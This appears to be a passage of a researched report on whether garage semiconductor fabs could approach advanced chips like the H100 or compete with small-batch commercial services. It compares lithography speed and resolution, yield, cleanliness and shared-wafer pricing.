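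The paper's abstract mentions aligning features with sub-micron precision, but the results section gives an alignment accuracy of 5 µm. The sub-micron figure seems to describe how finely the stage moves, and the 5 µm figure how well the whole system lines up a new pattern with an old one. An error of 5 µm is tolerable in a single transistor if the designer leaves wide margins around it, but it would ruin a dense circuit.

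For comparison, Gonzalez and colleagues list a commercial maskless machine from Heidelberg Instruments that draws 1 µm features and aligns to 0.5 µm. It costs at least $100,000. For more than thirty times the price, a buyer gets only twice the resolution but ten times the alignment accuracy.

Speed is a smaller problem. Each exposure covers about 0.6 mm², so the stepper would need about 1,350 exposures for one layer of the H100's 814 mm² die. At eight seconds each, that takes three hours. This estimate leaves out the time for moving, focusing and overlapping the fields. It also assumes a larger stage, because the present one holds samples of at most 1 cm by 1 cm. Even if the extra steps doubled the time, one layer would take about six hours.

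Those hours wouldn't produce anything like an H100, and a faster projector wouldn't change that. At the density of the Intel 4004, which used a 10 µm process, 814 mm² has room for about 150,000 transistors. Shrinking everything to 5 µm would raise the number to about 600,000, compared with the H100's 80 billion.

### Electron beams

A scanning electron microscope makes an image by sweeping a focused beam of electrons across a sample and detecting what comes off it. The same beam can expose resist. To convert the microscope into a writer, the owner adds a pattern generator, which steers the beam along the shapes in a design file, and usually a beam blanker, which cuts the beam off between shapes. INFLIBNET's *Electron Beam Lithography (EBL)* says researchers usually convert a microscope because dedicated commercial writers cost more than $1 million. Zeloof also converted his repaired microscope.

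The electrons' wavelength is around a hundredth of a nanometre or less, so diffraction hardly matters. The University of Houston's *Electron Beam Lithography* lists a minimum feature size of 7 nm for a dedicated writer at Rice University. *Resolution Limits of Electron-beam Lithography toward the Atomic Scale*, from MIT, treats features below 10 nm as routine. Dense patterns are harder, and Ramm (2018), in *Electron Beam Lithography*, gives about 25 nm for closely packed lines and spaces. That is still finer than an immersion scanner's single-exposure limit, so a good converted microscope might draw narrower lines than a machine that costs tens of millions of dollars.

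Electron scattering is one reason the lines can't get much narrower. Some electrons spread sideways in the resist, while others pass through it, bounce off atoms in the silicon and come back up. Both expose resist outside the intended shape. Each shape therefore adds to its neighbours' exposure, so lines in a crowded area need a different dose from isolated ones. Ramm notes that varying the dose from place to place reduces this proximity effect but makes writing much more complicated.

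A faster beam spreads less in the resist. JEOL USA, part of a company that makes electron-beam writers, gives this as a reason for running its machine at 100 kilovolts. Ordinary scanning electron microscopes usually reach only about 30 kilovolts. The resist also limits how fine the pattern can be, because of the size of its molecules and because the developer doesn't stop exactly at the edge of the exposed area.

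The beam also drifts as temperatures change and electric charge builds up, so operators recalibrate it regularly. It can reach only a small field before the stage has to move, and each new field has to line up with the last. The Rice machine writes fields 100 µm or 1 mm on a side, so an 814 mm² die would need more than 800 large fields or about 81,000 small ones. The joins between fields are accurate to ±15 nm.

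That machine's overlay is ±20 nm. By Lin's one-to-five ratio of overlay to line width, this suits lines about 100 nm wide, although the beam can draw 7 nm lines. A converted microscope would probably do worse, because its stage only has to bring a sample into view. The University of Houston recommends a dedicated writer over a microscope because it is faster, has better resolution and takes much less training to use.

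### How long an electron beam takes

The writing time for one layer is easy to estimate:

t = D × A × ρ / I

D is the dose, the electric charge that each square centimetre of resist needs. A is the area of the chip, ρ is the share of that area the beam has to expose, and I is the beam current, the charge the beam delivers per second. With a dose of 300 microcoulombs (µC) per cm², the H100's area of 8.14 cm², a pattern covering 30% of it and a current of 1 nanoampere (nA), exposing one layer of one chip takes about 730,000 seconds, or 8.5 days.

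The dose in this example is realistic, if slightly low. The University of Houston lists 350 µC/cm² for PMMA, a cheap and common resist, and 700 µC/cm² for HSQ, another high-resolution resist that costs 25 times as much per millilitre. The Rice writer's current ranges from 50 picoamperes (pA) to 100 nA. With the area and the density unchanged, the times are:

| Dose | 50 pA | 1 nA | 100 nA |
|---|---|---|---|
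| 300 µC/cm² | 170 days | 8.5 days | 2.0 hours |
| 350 µC/cm² (PMMA) | 198 days | 9.9 days | 2.4 hours |
| 700 µC/cm² (HSQ) | 396 days | 20 days | 4.7 hours |

The 100 nA column is optimistic because a machine can't combine its highest current with its finest lines. Electrons repel each other, so a stronger beam makes a wider spot. The electronics that steer the beam also limit writing speed. JEOL's scanner runs at 125 MHz. If it can visit 125 million positions per second, and the positions are 10 nm apart, covering 30% of the die takes at least 5.4 hours at any current. At a spacing of 5 nm, the minimum is almost 22 hours.

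None of these times includes moving the stage or recalibrating the beam. At 8.5 days per layer, fifty layers would take about 14 months. Drawing the coarser layers with light might cut the total by more than half, but that would still be the time for a single chip, with no allowance for failures. A long write also gives the beam more time to drift.

Under the same assumptions, a small chip of 1 mm² takes only about 15 minutes per layer. That fits the aim of Zeloof's company, Fab2, to turn prototypes around in hours.

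### Tennant's law

The trade-off between fine lines and speed is steeper than the writing-time formula suggests. In the 1990s, Donald Tennant compared many lithography methods and found that the area a tool could pattern per second fell with the fifth power of its resolution. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* writes the rule as:

Aₜ = kₜ × R⁵

Aₜ is the area patterned per second, R is the smallest feature size, and kₜ is a constant that rises as technology improves. In 1995, kₜ was about 4.3 per cubic nanometre per second. Halving the feature size makes a tool 32 times slower. With the 1995 constant, patterning 814 mm² takes about five hours at 100 nm, a week at 50 nm, almost two years at 20 nm and 60 years at 10 nm. Modern machines are faster, but they still slow down sharply as features get smaller.

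*Will stochastics be the ultimate limiter for nanopatterning?* offers an explanation for the fifth power. Two of the five powers come from geometry, because halving a spot's width fits four times as many spots in the same area. The other three come from randomness. Electrons arrive at random, so the beam has to cause enough chemical changes in each block of resist to be sure of exposing it. The paper calculates that each block needs an average of 144 changes for a failure rate of one in a billion, assuming that a block fails if it gets fewer than half that number. A block half as wide has an eighth of the volume, so at the same beam intensity it takes eight times as long to collect its 144 changes.

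Commercial scanners escaped the rule for decades because they print so much at once. The same paper estimates that an immersion scanner exposes about 100 billion pixels in parallel, compared with two million for the Hacker Fab stepper and a single pixel for an ordinary electron beam. The scanners' lamps and lasers were also bright enough that randomness didn't limit them. Multi-beam tools can recover some of the advantage of printing in parallel, but each beam is still subject to the same trade-off.

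EUV has brought the problem back because its light is hard to make. The Semiconductor Engineering article, written before EUV went into mass production, called it painfully slow. ASML has since made it much faster by making the source brighter. Evertiq's *ASML unveils EUV light source upgrade to boost chip output by 50%* (2026) reports 600 watts of EUV light and 220 wafers per hour today, with 1,000 watts and about 330 wafers per hour expected by 2030. At 220 wafers per hour, with about sixty H100-sized dies on each wafer, a scanner patterns one layer of a die in about a quarter of a second.

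### What an EUV scanner contains

The H100 belongs to the 5 nm family of processes, and ASML sells EUV scanners for mass production at the 7 nm and 5 nm nodes. No lamp or ordinary laser produces enough light at the EUV wavelength of 13.5 nm, so the scanner has to make its own. A generator fires droplets of molten tin about 25 µm wide into a chamber, 50,000 of them per second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. TRUMPF, which makes the laser, says five stages of amplification raise its average power to more than 30 kilowatts. Only about 2% of that power comes out as EUV light.

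The exploding tin would soon coat the mirror that collects the light. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* describes a constant flow of gas that turns the stray tin into gaseous compounds and carries them away, so the mirror lasts more than a year.

Almost everything absorbs EUV light, including air and glass, so the light has to travel through a near-vacuum and the scanner needs mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 thin layers and a surface smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. ASML says that if the mirrors were as big as Germany, their highest mountain would be 1 mm tall. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so the source has to be very powerful because less than 3% would remain after ten mirrors.

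The mask is also a mirror. Its pattern is four times larger than the image on the wafer, so its flaws also shrink when projected, as Silicon Almanac's *Writing with light* explains for scanners in general. Each exposure covers up to 26 by 33 mm, just enough for an H100 die. The mask and the wafer must move in step at high speed and stay aligned to about a nanometre. *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (van Gerven, 2025) gives the newest machine's overlay as 0.7 nm at 175 wafers per hour.

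An EUV machine costs $200 million to $300 million and has more than 100,000 parts, according to the Korea Herald. ASML is the only company that sells these machines. Nikon and Canon, which once led the lithography industry, never brought one to market.

China's experience gives some idea of how hard it would be to copy an EUV machine. Jacobs reports in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that a state-backed team that included former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. People close to the project thought 2030 was a more realistic date for a working chip than the official target of 2028.

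A Shanghai start-up has also shown a prototype of the light source alone. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that the prototype's performance is far below what a commercial machine needs, and that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV scanner within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, says a South Korean company could also claim to have made EUV light and printed a pattern with it, but this would mean little for commercial production. A skilled amateur might conceivably make a little EUV light one day, but would still lack the mirrors, the mask, the stages and most of the power.

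The older 193 nm immersion technology is hardly more accessible. China has a national programme to build its own immersion scanners for the 28 nm node. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the first five machines had only just gone to chip factories for testing that July.

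## What else does an advanced chip need?

A converted electron microscope might be able to draw lines as narrow as those on an advanced chip, although only slowly and over a small area. But those lines would exist only in resist. To turn them into a working chip, a fab also has to shape silicon in three dimensions, deposit films a few atoms thick and wire up billions of transistors, with almost no defects.

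Zeloof's first chip, the Z1, took 66 steps, four masks and about 12 hours to make. Production in a modern fab takes hundreds to thousands of steps, according to *Dynamic Multi-Criteria Bottleneck Severity Index (DMBSI) for Semiconductor Wafer Manufacturing* (2026), a study of factory bottlenecks. Wang (2026) writes in *Between Spark and Silicon* that a wafer spends about 12 weeks in production, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes.

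The number of masks has grown too. TSMC's 5 nm process, the family to which the H100 belongs, can use EUV for up to 14 layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology*. TSMC's original 3 nm process has about 25 EUV layers, according to the newsletter SemiAnalysis. TrendForce reports that Samsung uses 20 at 3 nm and plans a number in the high twenties at 2 nm. These figures count only the finest layers, and older scanners print the rest. One Intel wiring layer alone took three EUV exposures and more than 40 steps, according to SemiAnalysis, before Intel tried replacing them with a single exposure on a newer machine.

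### Transistors in three dimensions

The garage transistors are planar, so the gate lies flat on top of the channel. This works well when the gate is 10 µm long. In a very short channel, the drain is so close to the source that its electric field pulls current through even when the gate is off. The gate controls the silicon just beneath it, but current leaks through the silicon deeper down.

Chipmakers solved this by wrapping the gate around the channel. In a FinFET, the channel is a thin upright fin, and the gate covers three of its sides. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) reports that Intel introduced this design at 22 nm and other companies followed at 16 and 14 nm. The H100 uses FinFETs. By the 3 nm generation, the fins are about 5 nm wide, or roughly 20 silicon atoms across.

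In the next design, gate-all-around, the gate surrounds the channel completely. Samsung adopted it at 3 nm, and in *Clash of the Foundries*, SemiAnalysis expects every leading-edge process to use it from 2 nm until the end of the decade. To make one of these transistors, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and cuts them into strips. It then etches away the silicon-germanium, leaving suspended silicon ribbons, and coats every side of each ribbon with insulator and metal. Intel (2026) combines such transistors with power wiring on the back of the wafer and links the two through tiny vertical connections.

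A garage fab doesn't need any of this to make chips like those of the 1970s. But it couldn't reach the H100's density just by shrinking its planar transistors, even with perfect lithography.

### Doping, insulators and etching

When a garage fab dopes silicon with spin-on glass and a furnace, the dopant spreads sideways under the gate nearly as far as it sinks into the wafer, often several hundred nanometres. That hardly matters under a 10 µm gate, but under a 20 nm gate the source and drain would merge. Commercial fabs use an ion implanter, in which the beam's energy sets how deep the dopant atoms go and its current controls how many go in. A short burst of heat then repairs the crystal before the atoms can move far.

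The gate insulator also has to become much thinner. For the Z1, Zeloof grew gate oxides less than about 75 nm thick. He tested one 25 nm film to destruction, and it failed at 21.7 volts. A high-quality oxide should withstand a little over 1 volt per nanometre, so his was decent for a home furnace. An advanced transistor needs an insulator that behaves like about 1 nm of silicon dioxide, but electrons tunnel through real silicon dioxide that thin. Chipmakers therefore use materials based on hafnium oxide, which give the gate the same control through a thicker film.

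They deposit that film by atomic layer deposition. One gas reacts with the surface until it covers the surface, and pumps remove the leftover gas. A second gas then reacts with the new layer. Each cycle typically adds about 0.1 nm or less, so a 2 nm film takes at least 20 cycles. Because each reaction stops by itself, the film grows evenly even on the underside of a ribbon, where a coating sprayed from above would leave gaps.

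Etching is closer to a home lab's reach. Acid etches sideways as well as down. Zeloof's recipe takes 20 minutes to etch through 600 nm of oxide, and by then the acid should have widened each opening by about 600 nm on every side. A plasma etcher drives ions straight down into the wafer and leaves steep walls. Hacker Fab and Hartensveld, the maker with the garden shed, both have one. An advanced fab needs more control, because its etchers have to stop on films a few atoms thick and remove one material without damaging the next.

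Dangerous gases are a practical limit on all these processes. Besides silane and chlorine, commercial fabs commonly use arsine and phosphine for doping, and tiny concentrations of either can kill. Factories have sealed gas cabinets, leak detectors, exhaust treatment and trained emergency staff, which would be very hard to provide in a house. Home builders avoid such gases by, for example, buying wafers that are already coated, but this limits the structures they can make.

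### Polishing, wiring and inspection

Every patterned layer leaves bumps on the wafer. The Hacker Fab stepper can tolerate them because it keeps an image sharp over a depth of about 6.6 µm. The same calculation gives a depth of only about 120 nm for a standard EUV scanner. Commercial fabs therefore polish the wafer flat with a chemical slurry at many points in the process. Zeloof's equipment list for the Z2 has no polishing machine, and the chip's cross-section shows a stepped surface.

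An advanced chip has a dozen or more layers of metal wiring, mostly copper, because copper conducts better than aluminium. Copper is hard to etch, so the fab cuts trenches in an insulator, lines them with a barrier, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess. The barrier keeps copper atoms out of the silicon, where they can ruin transistors. Zeloof's Z1 and Z2 each have a single layer of aluminium wiring. He measured one of his aluminium films and found twice the normal resistance, which he attributes to oxygen and other gases trapped during deposition.

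Professional fabs also struggled with the change to copper. Semiconductor Digest calls copper a "huge challenge" for Taiwan's major foundries at the 130 nm node. That node is more than 20 years old but still far beyond anything a garage fab has made.

The chemicals also have to be purer. Advanced fabs buy acids with metal impurities measured in parts per trillion. A hobbyist who gets hydrofluoric acid from rust remover doesn't know which metals it contains. Zeloof made good 10 µm transistors with impure chemicals, but that doesn't show how many would work on a chip with millions of them.

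A fab also has to detect problems before the chip is finished. Zeloof snapped one test chip in half to examine its layers with his electron microscope. Commercial fabs inspect wafers throughout production without breaking them, so engineers can catch a fault before spending more weeks on the wafer. Even alignment is hard to check. Applied Materials' *New Ways to Shrink* explains that fabs usually measure it using marks between the chips, but the features that have to line up are at least ten times smaller than the marks and can be misaligned even when the marks match.

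### Defects and yield

Engineers often estimate yield with the Poisson formula:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the share of dies that work, A is the area of a die, and D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per unit area. The formula assumes that defects occur at random and that one is enough to ruin a die, so Y is the chance that a die has none.

At 0.1 defects per cm², the H100's 814 mm² die would have a yield of about 44%. At 1 defect per cm², the yield falls to 0.03%, or roughly one working die in 3,400. A 1 mm² chip would still have a yield of 99% at that defect density.

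TSMC's figures are near the good end of this range. Cutress (2020), in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, reports 0.10 to 0.11 defects per cm² for the company's 5 nm process early in volume production. Cutress says a rate below 0.5 is usually good, but by the formula, a rate of 0.5 would leave only about 2% of H100-sized dies perfect. Intel reported 0.4 for its 18A process in September 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Gelsinger fires back at recent stories about 18A's poor yields*. In 2026, TechSpot's *Intel troubled 18A chip process finally running smoothly* cited an analyst note estimating that the rate was probably close to 0.1. Intel thus seems to have taken most of two years to cut its defect rate by about three quarters.

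The formula is only a rough guide. Real defects often come in clusters, which leaves more dies untouched than the formula predicts, and spare circuits can make some of the others usable. But a die without defects can still fail. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* mentions dies that are too slow, use too much power or break down in stress tests.

Zeloof's Z2 gives a very rough defect density for a garage fab. At least one of his 15 chips worked completely, so this estimate assumes a yield of one in 15. His wording leaves the chip's area slightly unclear, but it was probably 2.4 mm². The formula gives about 110 defects per cm², around a thousand times TSMC's figure.

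One working chip out of 15 is a small sample, so the true yield could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%, which corresponds to between 50 and 270 defects per cm². More of the chips may have worked, because Zeloof hadn't finished testing them. One defect could also disable several connected transistors at once.

| Die area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | At 1 per cm² | At 110 per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
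| 0.1 mm² | 99.99% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 2.4 mm² (Z2) | 99.8% | 98% | 7% |
| 12 mm² (Intel 4004) | 99% | 89% | 0.0002% |
| 100 mm² | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 814 mm² (H100) | 44% | 0.03% | Practically zero |

The last column suggests that a garage fab can get decent yields if it keeps its chips very small. A tenfold improvement would raise the yield of a chip the size of the 4004 to about 27%, but would not usefully raise the yield of one the size of the H100. Finer features would also lower yields, because particles too small to harm a 10 µm transistor would become fatal defects.

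### Is a Class 100 shed as clean as a large fab?

Hartensveld's shed measured about 40 particles per cubic foot, which is within the Class 100 limit. PC Gamer described Class 100 as the category that TSMC, Intel and Samsung use. Thubron, in *DIY chip lab turns backyard shed into Class 100 cleanroom*, wrote more cautiously that the shed qualified "at least in terms of particle count".

Class 100 is the old American name for Class 5 in the international standard ISO 14644-1. It allows 3,520 particles of 0.5 µm or larger per cubic metre, or 100,000 of 0.1 µm or larger. ISO Class 1 allows only ten of 0.1 µm or larger. Hartensveld's reading equals about 1,400 particles of 0.5 µm or larger per cubic metre. If the shed's air has the mix of particle sizes that the standard assumes, it contains about 40,000 particles of 0.1 µm or larger per cubic metre, about 4,000 times the Class 1 limit.

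In large modern fabs, the wafers travel in sealed pods that open only into small, very clean enclosures on the tools. The surrounding hall, where people walk, can have air no cleaner than the shed's. *Semiconductor Processing*, an anonymous online reference, therefore oversimplifies when it says that chip fabrication takes place in ISO Class 1 cleanrooms. PC Gamer's comparison may be fair for the hall, but not for the air that touches the wafers.

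*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) describes groups of connected machines in which robots move wafers between process chambers without exposing them to air. Someone making chips in a shed has to carry the wafers between tools by hand.

The size of the particles matters even more than their number. A 0.5 µm particle may do no harm on a 10 µm transistor, but on an H100 it would cover an area that holds about 20 transistors on average. A particle of 10 or 20 nm can block or connect lines on an advanced chip, and the Class 100 limit for 0.5 µm particles does not cover particles that small.

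### Packaging and memory

Zeloof designed the Z1 to fit a standard housing with 24 pins, which is enough for a simple amplifier. An AI accelerator needs more connections, because it can do arithmetic much faster than ordinary memory can supply the numbers.

The H100 processor sits next to six stacks of high-bandwidth memory, although some versions use only five. Each stack consists of several memory dies connected vertically through the silicon. TSMC places the stacks and the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. Grunewald and Phenicie write that packaging chips is less complex than making them but not trivial, and that Taiwanese companies dominate advanced packaging.

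A garage fab with a perfect H100 die would still need memory, an interposer and precise assembly. It would probably have to buy the memory from one of the few companies that make it. The common version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, about 32 billion times the capacity of Hartensveld's homemade 20-bit array.

### Why recipes are hard to copy

A written recipe can leave out details such as residue on the chamber walls, the humidity or how an operator rinses a wafer. Engineers learn from experience which of these matter.

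Intel found it difficult to transfer new technologies even between its own factories. In the 1980s, yield fell every time Intel moved a new technology into production and recovered only later. The company called this pattern the "Intel U", after the shape of the yield curve, according to the *Intel Technology Journal* (1998). Competitors had higher yields and transferred new technologies faster.

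The problem grew with the 1 µm generation. McDonald explains in *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method* that earlier processes had relatively few variables, so engineers could easily find the cause of an unexpected result. At 1 µm, Intel began to need a formal method for checking each step against a target. Gasser (1998) reviewed that generation in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* and found that uncontrolled changes by engineers could limit output. The engineers were trying to improve the process, but each change made the new factory less like the one where the process already worked.

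Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly. STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by a Stanford entrepreneurship programme, describes factories with the same equipment, recipes, air conditioning and even paint and tiles. The speaker says the policy "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they want to adjust their own factories.

A garage fab is in a much harder position because it can't buy the same machines, and its tools are often one of a kind. Intel had its difficulties at 1 µm, a feature size only about five times finer than Hacker Fab's shortest gate. Open instructions help, as the copies of Hacker Fab's stepper show, but a group that copies a tool still has to work out its own process.

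Even the best-equipped companies get very different yields. Grunewald and Phenicie cite reported early yields of 10–20% for Samsung's 3 nm process and 60–80% for TSMC's. The comparison is imperfect because the two processes used different transistor designs and possibly different test chips, but it shows that money and access to EUV machines don't guarantee a good yield.

### Can AI supply the missing know-how?

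AI might replace some of this experience by suggesting experiments and interpreting the results. Two studies from 2026 found that language models can do narrow versions of this work, but both used simulations.

In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) asked agents built on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 to optimise atomic layer deposition by finding how long each gas should flow for the film to reach its full growth per cycle. Each model had ten runs from each of two starting points on five simulated processes. The agents reported success in all but one of the 200 runs, and on average asked for between about 5 and 26 test depositions. A small lab could manage that many if it had the deposition tool and a way to measure the films.

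But the agents were not always right when they reported success. On one slow process, the GPT-5 agent started from very short gas pulses and chose settings that gave only 86% of full growth on average. The chosen times also varied a lot between runs. The simulation did not include problems that take experience to diagnose, such as leaking valves or contaminated chambers. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

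*VPEvolve* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied an agent to optical proximity correction, which distorts patterns in advance. The agent edited correction recipes, tested them in a commercial simulator and kept notes on what it learned. On 20 small layouts based on a 45 nm process, with ten attempts each, it cut the average worst error in edge position from 18.3 to 5.4 nm for the gate layer and from 22.1 to 15.7 nm for the first wiring layer. Averaged over both layers, a standard optimisation method barely improved on the starting recipe.

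These are large gains, but Li and colleagues made no wafers. Their agent also relied on a commercial tool and a fixed model of how the process prints. A garage fab would need its own measurements to build such a model, and its process might change from week to week. The approach could still help a student lab correct patterns for a cheap stepper, once the lab's process is stable enough.

Neither study shows that AI can get a new fab working, raise the yield of a real one or replace equipment a lab doesn't have. AI may shorten the search for a good recipe, but someone still has to run the experiments. Wang notes that AI can speed up the computation needed to make masks without getting wafers through the factory any faster.

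## Does a garage fab match a small-batch commercial one?

To compete with a small-batch commercial fab, a garage fab only has to match what customers can buy, which is often made on processes 20 or more years old. The evidence suggests that it can compete on turnaround, because a student lab can make a simple device in a day, while a commercial order takes months. The evidence doesn't show that it can compete on performance, and it is cheaper only for a handful of chips at best.

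### Shared wafer runs

A design normally needs its own set of masks, which can cost tens of thousands of dollars even on an old process. In a shared run, also called a shuttle or multi-project wafer, many customers put their designs on one set of masks. Each customer pays for part of the area and gets a limited number of dies. *Öppet kisel firar*, an article in the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen, compares this to carpooling.

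Europractice, a European service that arranges shared runs, publishes its prices for 2026. Universities often get a discount, but at the standard rates the smallest orders cost:

| Process | Smallest order | Price |
|---|---|---|
| X-FAB 350 nm, simplest version | 10 mm² | €6,750 |
| UMC 180 nm | 25 mm² | €16,750 |
| IHP 130 nm | 0.8 mm² | €3,600 |
| UMC 65 nm | 16 mm² | €43,750 |
| GlobalFoundries 28 nm | 4 mm² | €49,720 |
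| GlobalFoundries 12 nm | 4 mm² | €110,000 |

The IHP price includes 40 dies, or €90 per die. The X-FAB price includes 50 dies, and each extra one costs only €25, so most of the price covers setting up the run. The list also includes TSMC's 7 nm process, with two deadlines in 2026 and prices on request.

IHP, a German research institute with its own fab, said in 2025 that fabrication took about six months on its plain 130 nm process and eight on a version with faster transistors. Customers may also have to wait for a run to start. UMC's full-size 180 nm service, for example, had only two deadlines in 2026.

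The cheapest chips come from wafer.space, a Singapore company founded by former Google employee Tim Ansell. Its *GF180MCU Run 3* offers 1,000 dies of 4.9 mm² each for $3,000, made on GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process. An early price of $2,000 ended on 30 September 2026, according to wafer.space's *Budget silicon manufacturing*. For another $1,500, the company mounts the dies on small circuit boards.

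Delivery takes about four to six months. The first run closed in November 2025, and chips began to arrive the following May. In *GF180MCU Run 2*, wafer.space set a deadline of 14 July 2026 for designs and promised dies early in the fourth quarter. The company checks layouts against the foundry's rules, but customers are responsible for their own designs. Its published steps run from fabrication to dicing and delivery and do not include an electrical test of each die.

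Amateurs and students already use these runs to make chips far beyond what any garage fab can make. The first run included a processor meant to run Linux and, in another slot, analogue circuits by 14 beginners in Japan. The second run includes a small AI accelerator that multiplies 8-by-8 matrices and has two kilobytes of data memory.

### Tiny Tapeout and the Efabless shutdown

Tiny Tapeout makes the shares smaller still by booking space on shared runs at 130 or 180 nm and dividing it into tiles. GF180MCU PDK's *Manufacturing*, part of the documentation for GlobalFoundries' 180 nm process, calls this the cheapest and easiest way to get a design onto silicon.

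A standard tile on the earlier 130 nm chips measures about 160 by 100 µm and holds about 1,000 logic gates, according to Tiny Tapeout's *FAQ*. A simple gate takes two to four transistors, so one tile has room for several thousand transistors. The chips run at 50 MHz or more. Each chip carries all the designs from its run, and the customer gets one chip on a development board.

JKU Linz, an Austrian university, advertised a €195 workshop that included a tile and remote testing. A development kit with the chip cost another €315 with shipping, for a total of €510.

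Under its *Terms and Conditions*, Tiny Tapeout sells its chips "as is", and neither it nor its manufacturers test them. If a design doesn't work and the customer is not at fault, the customer gets a voucher for a later run. If the whole run falls through, the customer gets a refund.

The seven production runs with a recorded shipping date shipped between 7.5 and 15 months after the submission deadline, with a median of about 8.5 months. The slowest was TT08, which was affected by the collapse of Efabless, the American company that organised shared runs on the 130 nm process at the SkyWater foundry.

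Efabless' *Affordable Design Submission* offered a tile, fabrication, packaging and a development board for $300. Efabless shut down unexpectedly in early 2025 after a funding round fell through, according to Tiny Tapeout's *Customer FAQs* (2025). A successor called ChipFoundry acquired the chips from Tiny Tapeout's TT08 run, and the TT10 run never went ahead. In September 2025 Tiny Tapeout thought TT09 was unlikely to survive. It now sells a TT09 kit in its shop, so the foundry evidently finished at least some of those chips.

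Tiny Tapeout moved most of the stranded designs to an IHP run paid for by the German government. Those chips could go only to the EU and Switzerland, and only on loan for up to two years.

Paid runs resumed that autumn, with ChipFoundry restarting the SkyWater service in September and wafer.space's first run closing in November. Tiny Tapeout had nine public runs with deadlines in 2026. The service has therefore recovered, but at a higher price. A development kit cost €100 in 2025, in line with the old subsidised price, and JKU Linz later put it at €300.

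### University and speciality fabs

University nanofabrication centres rent out professional tools by the hour. The university maintains the tools, but users train on each machine and process their own wafers, so it can't promise a working chip. Rates vary, and companies usually pay more than academics. At an assumed $50 an hour, ten hours of tool time would cost $500.

These tools are much better than a garage fab's. According to Gonzalez and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon's laboratory has a machine that draws 1 µm features and aligns layers to within 0.5 µm, although it needs physical masks. A researcher who can book a maskless tool could change a design as quickly as a hobbyist, but the main obstacle is getting access.

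Speciality fabs sell small lots made with unusual processes. Europractice lists high-temperature silicon carbide chips from Fraunhofer IISB at €10,900 for a 2.5 by 5 mm block. Graphenea makes graphene devices at €1,200 for 4 cm², and the Norwegian institute SINTEF charges €52,000 for three wafers of tiny piezoelectric devices, which move when a voltage is applied.

Some runs are open only to selected customers. NW-AI Hub (2026), part of a US defence programme for microelectronics, planned a 28 nm run for 20 to 25 projects from American organisations. Relevance to national security was one of the selection criteria, and participants may not send the chips abroad. According to NW-AI Hub's *Upcoming CXR Shuttle*, TSMC will make the chips, and the target date for sending TSMC the designs is 10 November 2026.

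Commercial foundries can serve both defence customers and hobbyists. Course slides from Tampere University list aerospace and defence among SkyWater's markets, and hobbyists can use its 130 nm process through Tiny Tapeout.

### The garage and the commercial fab compared

| | Zeloof's Z2 | Hacker Fab, Carnegie Mellon | Tiny Tapeout | IHP through Europractice | wafer.space |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
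| Feature size or node | 10 µm gates | 5 µm gates | 130 or 180 nm | 130 nm | 180 nm |
| Transistors | 100 | Single transistors and test structures | Several thousand per tile | Depends on area | Enough for a small processor |
| Yield | At least 1 of 15 chips | No figure | None promised | No figure | No figure |
| Repeatability | No figure | "Reliable", without statistics | Established foundry process | Established foundry process | Established foundry process |
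| Turnaround | No figure (12 hours for the Z1) | Just under 10 hours in 2023 | 7.5–15 months | 6–8 months | About 4–6 months |
| Cost per chip | No figure | No figure | About €510, including a workshop | €90 | $3, or $4.50 mounted |

The table gives commercial costs per chip delivered because none of the three suppliers publishes a yield. Yields therefore cannot be compared directly, but a chip with hundreds of thousands of transistors is practical only if the failure rate is far below the Z2's estimated one in 37.

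The gap in density is also larger than the node names suggest. If a tile holds 4,000 transistors, it has about 250,000 per square millimetre, compared with about 40 for the Z2.

### What a 1,000-transistor circuit would cost

Suppose a student has designed a digital circuit with 1,000 transistors and wants to have it made, either in a garage fab or in a small-batch commercial one. The comparison excludes the cost of the design work.

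If a garage lab costs $70,000, as Carnegie Mellon's did, and lasts five years at 50 runs a year, the equipment costs $280 per run. Four hours of active work at $30 an hour add $120, and wafers and chemicals add perhaps $50, for a total of $450.

If the layout is as dense as the Z2's but shrunk to 5 µm gates, 1,000 transistors take up about 6 mm². Roughly ten such chips fit on the largest sample the Hacker Fab stepper can hold, so each chip costs $45 to make. The cost of a working chip depends on how often transistors fail:

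| Share of transistors that fail | Yield | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 37 (estimate for the Z2) | Practically zero | No realistic figure |
| 1 in 200 | 0.7% | $6,800 |
| 1 in 500 | 14% | $330 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | $120 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | $50 |

On Tiny Tapeout, the circuit would fit easily in one tile, and one chip would cost about €510 at JKU Linz's prices. At wafer.space, the smallest order would cost $4,500, including mounting. Even at 1 defect per cm², which is rather high, about 95% of the dies should work, so each working chip would cost about $4.70.

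With one failure in 500, the garage fab would be cheaper than Tiny Tapeout for a single chip, and cheaper than wafer.space for up to 13 working chips. Beyond 13, it would be cheaper to buy 1,000 from wafer.space. But a failure rate of one in 500 is more than 13 times lower than the estimate for the Z2, and nobody has published such a result from a garage fab.

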